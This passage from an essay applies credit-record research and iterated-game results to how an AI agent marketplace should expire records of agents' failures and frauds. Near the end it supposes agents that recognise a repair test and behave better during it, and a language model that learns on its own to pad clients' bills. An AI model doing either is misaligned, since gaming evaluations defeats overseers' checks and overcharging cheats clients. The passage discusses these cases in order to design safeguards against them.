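It is less certain that the law did harm overall. In the main calculation, the law added 66 percent to the losses caused by lenders' inability to tell borrowers apart. But the gains could equal the losses if lenders had been charging high markups, especially to riskier borrowers. The calculation also leaves out benefits outside the credit market, such as better job prospects.

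A similar shift occurred in the United States after credit bureaus removed public records other than bankruptcies from credit reports in 2017. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* found that people whose records were removed got more credit. Among people who had never had such a record, credit shifted away from those in parts of the market where these records had been common.

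The same thing could happen to new agents. Suppose 100 cleaners have done five jobs each. Eighty have clean records and will fail 4 percent of future jobs, while 20 have a failure on file and will fail 20 percent. If the marketplace deletes the failures, buyers see 100 identical records and expect each cleaner to fail 7.2 percent of the time. If a failed job costs $1,000, buyers will want an extra $32 off each job by the 80 good cleaners. The older cleaner would lose much less, because its 388 successes already set it apart.

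### Why deletion helped Swedish job seekers but not American ones

Employers also read credit files. In *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, Bos, Breza and Liberman (2018) estimate that each additional year with a default on file cost Swedish borrowers about $1,000 in wages, four times their loss of credit.

Their evidence comes from a change in when Swedish credit bureaus deleted defaults. Defaults were supposed to stay on file for three years, but before October 2003 the bureaus kept them until December 31 of the third year. After a computer upgrade, they deleted each default exactly three years after recording it. Somebody who defaulted in February 2000 therefore had a bad record for about eight months longer than somebody who defaulted in February 2001. People who defaulted late in either year had a bad record for about three years, so they served as a comparison group.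 Nobody in the study could have planned for the change, because the government announced it only in 2003.

About 43 percent of the 15,232 pawnshop customers in the study had worked throughout a typical earlier year. Deleting the default about five and a half months sooner raised that share by roughly 3 percentage points in the year of the deletion. Dobbie and colleagues found almost no effect in the United States. In tax records covering 3.5 million people, deleting a bankruptcy raised employment by an estimated 0.2 percentage points after three years, and the data rule out an effect above 0.4 points.

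Several differences between the studies could explain this. Dobbie and colleagues note that financial trouble is less common in Sweden. In surveys, 0.7 percent of Swedish households were behind on a loan other than a mortgage, while 20.8 percent of American households were late on some debt. A bad record therefore makes a Swedish applicant look much more unusual. The Swedish records were also only three or four years old, compared with seven for the American bankruptcies. Pawnshop customers may also have had little else to show an employer. Bos and colleagues found that the effect came almost entirely from people with less schooling.

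American employers also had little reason to care about the bankruptcies. Among workers who started in the same industry at similar wages, a deleted bankruptcy changed the chance of still having the same job three years later by at most 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 35.2 percent. The same bankruptcy flags predicted missed loan payments well. A purchasing agent should therefore consider both what an old failure predicts and how old it is. A cleaner's late deliveries two years ago may help predict whether it will meet its next deadline, but they are little help in predicting whether it will leak a customer file.

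The Swedish study also suggests that a marketplace should not reduce an agent's record to whether it has any failures. Lenders could see how many defaults a person had, while employers saw only whether there were any. After the defaults were deleted, credit increased only for people who had had many, but employment rose about as much for people who had had few as for people who had had many. Employers had apparently treated minor and serious defaulters alike because they couldn't tell them apart.

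### The case for forgetting

Forgetting could still be worthwhile if it gives people with bad records a reason to do better. In *Bankruptcy*, Elul and Gottardi (2015) model entrepreneurs who need a new loan for each project. Lenders don't know which entrepreneurs are good risks and can't see how hard they work. If lenders forget bankruptcies, entrepreneurs have less to fear from failing, so they may work less hard at first. But forgetting also lets entrepreneurs who would otherwise be shut out forever start another project, with a reputation to protect again.

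In the model, forgetting old failures raises the combined profits of lenders and entrepreneurs if there are not too many risky borrowers and effort is not too hard to sustain. No lender would forget voluntarily, because each one does better by avoiding borrowers it knows are risky. A government, or the marketplace in the case of AI agents, therefore has to require forgetting.

How much deterrence is lost depends on how long the record lasts. Take the earlier example of an agent that earns $50 a period and values a dollar next period at 95 cents today, so that honest work is worth $1,000. If a marketplace excludes it for T periods, the agent loses

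1,000 × (1 − 0.95ᵀ).

| Length of exclusion | Cost to the agent |
|---|---|
| 10 periods | $401 |
| 20 periods | $642 |
| 50 periods | $923 |
| Forever | $1,000 |

After an agent has been excluded for 50 periods, excluding it for longer adds little deterrence but still leaves it no reason to improve. Ending the exclusion after ten periods gives up most of the penalty. These figures apply only if the operator can't return under another name.

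Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo (2021), in *Memory and Markets*, give another argument, which doesn't depend on effort. In their model, sellers switch between good and bad at random, and buyers learn a seller's quality only after buying. Suppose 40 percent of sellers are good at any time, a good product is worth $2 to the buyer, a bad one is worth nothing, and either costs the seller $1. Buyers will then cover that cost only if a seller has at least a 50 percent chance of being good.

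A seller that has just delivered a bad product may later become good, and the chance that it is good rises over time towards 40 percent but never goes above it. If the record is permanent, nobody will ever buy from that seller again. Every good seller eventually turns bad and gets a bad record, so all trade stops, even if buyers knew every seller's quality at the start.

Deleting records can prevent this, but only if the marketplace keeps bad records long enough. Suppose 60 of 100 sellers are bad, and recent bad records identify 30 of them. The remaining 70 sellers include all 40 good ones, so a buyer who picks from this group has a 57 percent chance of getting a good product and will buy. Sellers whose bad records have expired join this group and get another chance.

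Good records can undo this. If they identify 20 of the good sellers, only 20 of the remaining 50 are good, and buyers stop trying sellers without a record. When average quality is low, Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo therefore recommend keeping bad records for a long time and good ones only briefly. They note that Elul and Gottardi instead argue for forgetting defaults and remembering repayments forever. The advice differs because Elul and Gottardi want to preserve a failed borrower's incentive to work, while Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo want to keep buyers willing to try unknown sellers.

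The assumption that sellers change seems realistic for AI agents, since an operator can replace the AI model behind an agent and keep the agent's name. But trade collapses in this model only if the average seller isn't worth hiring. In the retailer's market, new cleaners succeed 92 percent of the time, so buyers have reason to try them even if no records are deleted. Where buyers won't try them, a trial quota can give agents another chance without hiding their past failures.

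### What it costs never to forgive

Two agents that deal with each other directly also have to decide how long to keep punishing a failure, and a mistake can start a damaging cycle of retaliation. Suppose the purchasing agent's payment fails because of a bank error. The cleaner thinks the nonpayment was deliberate and skimps on the next batch, so the purchasing agent withholds the next payment, and so on.

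An agent playing tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. The table shows what happens if agent A defects by mistake in round 1. C means cooperate and D means defect, with A's move listed first.

| Round | Both play tit-for-tat | Both play contrite tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, C | D, C |
| 2 | C, D | C, D |
| 3 | D, C | C, C |
| 4 | C, D | C, C |

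With ordinary tit-for-tat, the agents take turns punishing each other until somebody makes another mistake. That second mistake is equally likely to restore cooperation or to leave both defecting, and a mistake during mutual defection starts the alternation again. Over a long enough series, the agents spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four possible outcomes. With the payoffs used earlier, each agent averages

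(3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25,

instead of the 3 points it would get from steady cooperation. Fewer mistakes don't raise this long-run average, because the agents then also take longer to escape from a feud. Grim trigger is worse still, since one mistake leaves both agents with about 1 point a round for good.

Generous tit-for-tat sometimes ignores a defection. If an agent forgives too often, though, its partner can gain by defecting on purpose. A deliberate defection gains the partner 2 points now and loses it 3 in the next round if the victim retaliates. If the victim forgives a share g of defections, the expected loss is 3(1 − g) points. Assuming that points in the next round are worth as much as points now, the partner gains nothing overall by defecting as long as g is no more than one-third. When each agent errs in 1 percent of its moves and forgives a third of defections, both average about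 2.97 points per round.

Under contrite tit-for-tat, the agent that erred instead accepts its punishment. In round 2, B retaliates and A cooperates. A then treats B's defection as justified and doesn't retaliate, so both cooperate from round 3. With the same error rate, each averages about 2.98.

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared generosity and contrition in computer tournaments and simulations. Generosity worked very well when the other strategies had not adapted to errors. Contrition worked even better once they had adapted, because it restored cooperation quickly without leaving the agent open to exploitation.

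Contrition works only if the agent knows that it made the mistake. If the purchasing agent thinks its payment went through, it will see the cleaner's skimped batch as an unprovoked defection and retaliate. A payment log that both agents can read would solve this. Generosity doesn't depend on the agents agreeing about who was at fault, so it's safer when their logs conflict.

### When software can prove it has changed

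A lender can't inspect a borrower to confirm that the cause of a default is gone, so it uses the time since the default as the best substitute. With software, an operator can often find the fault, repair it and run the same job again. A marketplace could therefore stop counting a failure once the operator proves that it has repaired the fault, however recent the failure is.

Suppose a cleaner spoiled a file because it misread an unusual postcode format. Its operator submits a corrected version, and the marketplace tests it in four steps:

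1. It runs the old version on the original file, to confirm that the supposed fault really caused the failure.
2. It runs the corrected version on that file and on new files with similar formats, which the operator has not seen.
3. It repeats a sample of ordinary jobs, in case the correction has damaged something else.
4. It ties the result to the version tested, so the failure counts again if the operator goes back to the old one.

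Files that trigger the fault provide much stronger evidence than ordinary work. If the fault had spoiled one job in 400, the marketplace would need about 1,200 clean ordinary jobs to show with 95 percent confidence even that the rate had fallen. But a corrected cleaner that still misread a fifth of files with unusual formats would have only about a 1 percent chance of getting through 20 of them without an error.

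This rule also avoids the main problem in Chile. Deleting a true record takes information away from buyers, who may then keep their own copies or trust everyone less. A repair test gives them new information, so they have a reason to use it voluntarily. It also lets them tell the repaired agent from the others, so they don't mistake agents with clean records for faulty ones.

The test can't undo the damage to the client. It may also be impossible to run if nobody saved the file or the failure depended on an outside service that has since changed, and small operators may struggle to pay for it. In such cases the marketplace still needs an expiry date for the failure. It should also keep a record of repaired failures, because an operator that repaired 30 faults in a year probably doesn't test its software well, even if every repair worked.

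### Accidents and frauds

A fixed date and a repair test have opposite weaknesses, depending on whether the agent failed by accident or cheated.

| | Expiry on a fixed date | Expiry on proof of repair |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental failure | Penalizes a repaired agent until the date, then clears even an unrepaired one | Clears the agent once it passes the test, but not while the fault remains |
| Deliberate fraud | Imposes a penalty that the operator can't shorten | Lets the operator cheat, change the agent's instructions and return |

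Suppose the postcode failure stays on the cleaner's record for a fixed period of one year, and the operator corrects the fault in a week. The cleaner then loses work for another 51 weeks because of a fault it no longer has, while a competitor that never corrected the same fault gets a clean record after a year. A repair test would stop counting the failure against each cleaner only once its fault was corrected.

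The test would be nearly useless for a padded bill. An operator that told its agent to overcharge can remove the instruction before the test and put it back afterwards. The agent may also recognize the test and behave better. Even if the change is real and permanent, other operators would learn from seeing the record cleared at once that they can cheat until somebody catches them.

In the example of the agent that earns $50 a period, suppose the marketplace catches one padded bill in 20. If the operator can pass a repair test after one period, being caught costs it $50, so the expected penalty for each padded bill is $2.50. With a ten-period exclusion, the expected penalty is about $20. The exclusion would have to last 32 periods to deter the operator from padding a bill by $40. Even permanent exclusion would not deter padding of more than $50, so the marketplace would then need more audits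 or a stake.

The period in which a fraud counts against an operator should start when the marketplace establishes the fraud. If it started on the day of the fraud, an operator that hid its cheating for long enough would face hardly any penalty. During that period, the fraud should also count against the operator's other agents.

Some cases fall between accident and fraud. A language model might learn to pad bills without anyone telling it to, and its operator may have collected the money without knowing. The marketplace can then apply both rules. A successful repair would restore the agent's forecast for future jobs, while the penalty on the operator would last until a fixed date. The penalty could be shorter if the operator reported the overcharging and refunded clients before anyone complained. That would give operators a reason to look for faults that make them money.

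The older cleaner's operator could therefore stop some of the 11 late or faulty jobs from counting against it now, by showing which faults caused them and that the current version no longer has those faults. Such evidence would not excuse a padded bill. If the client's allegation turns out to be true, the bill should count against the operator for the full period, even if the cleaner has billed correctly since.
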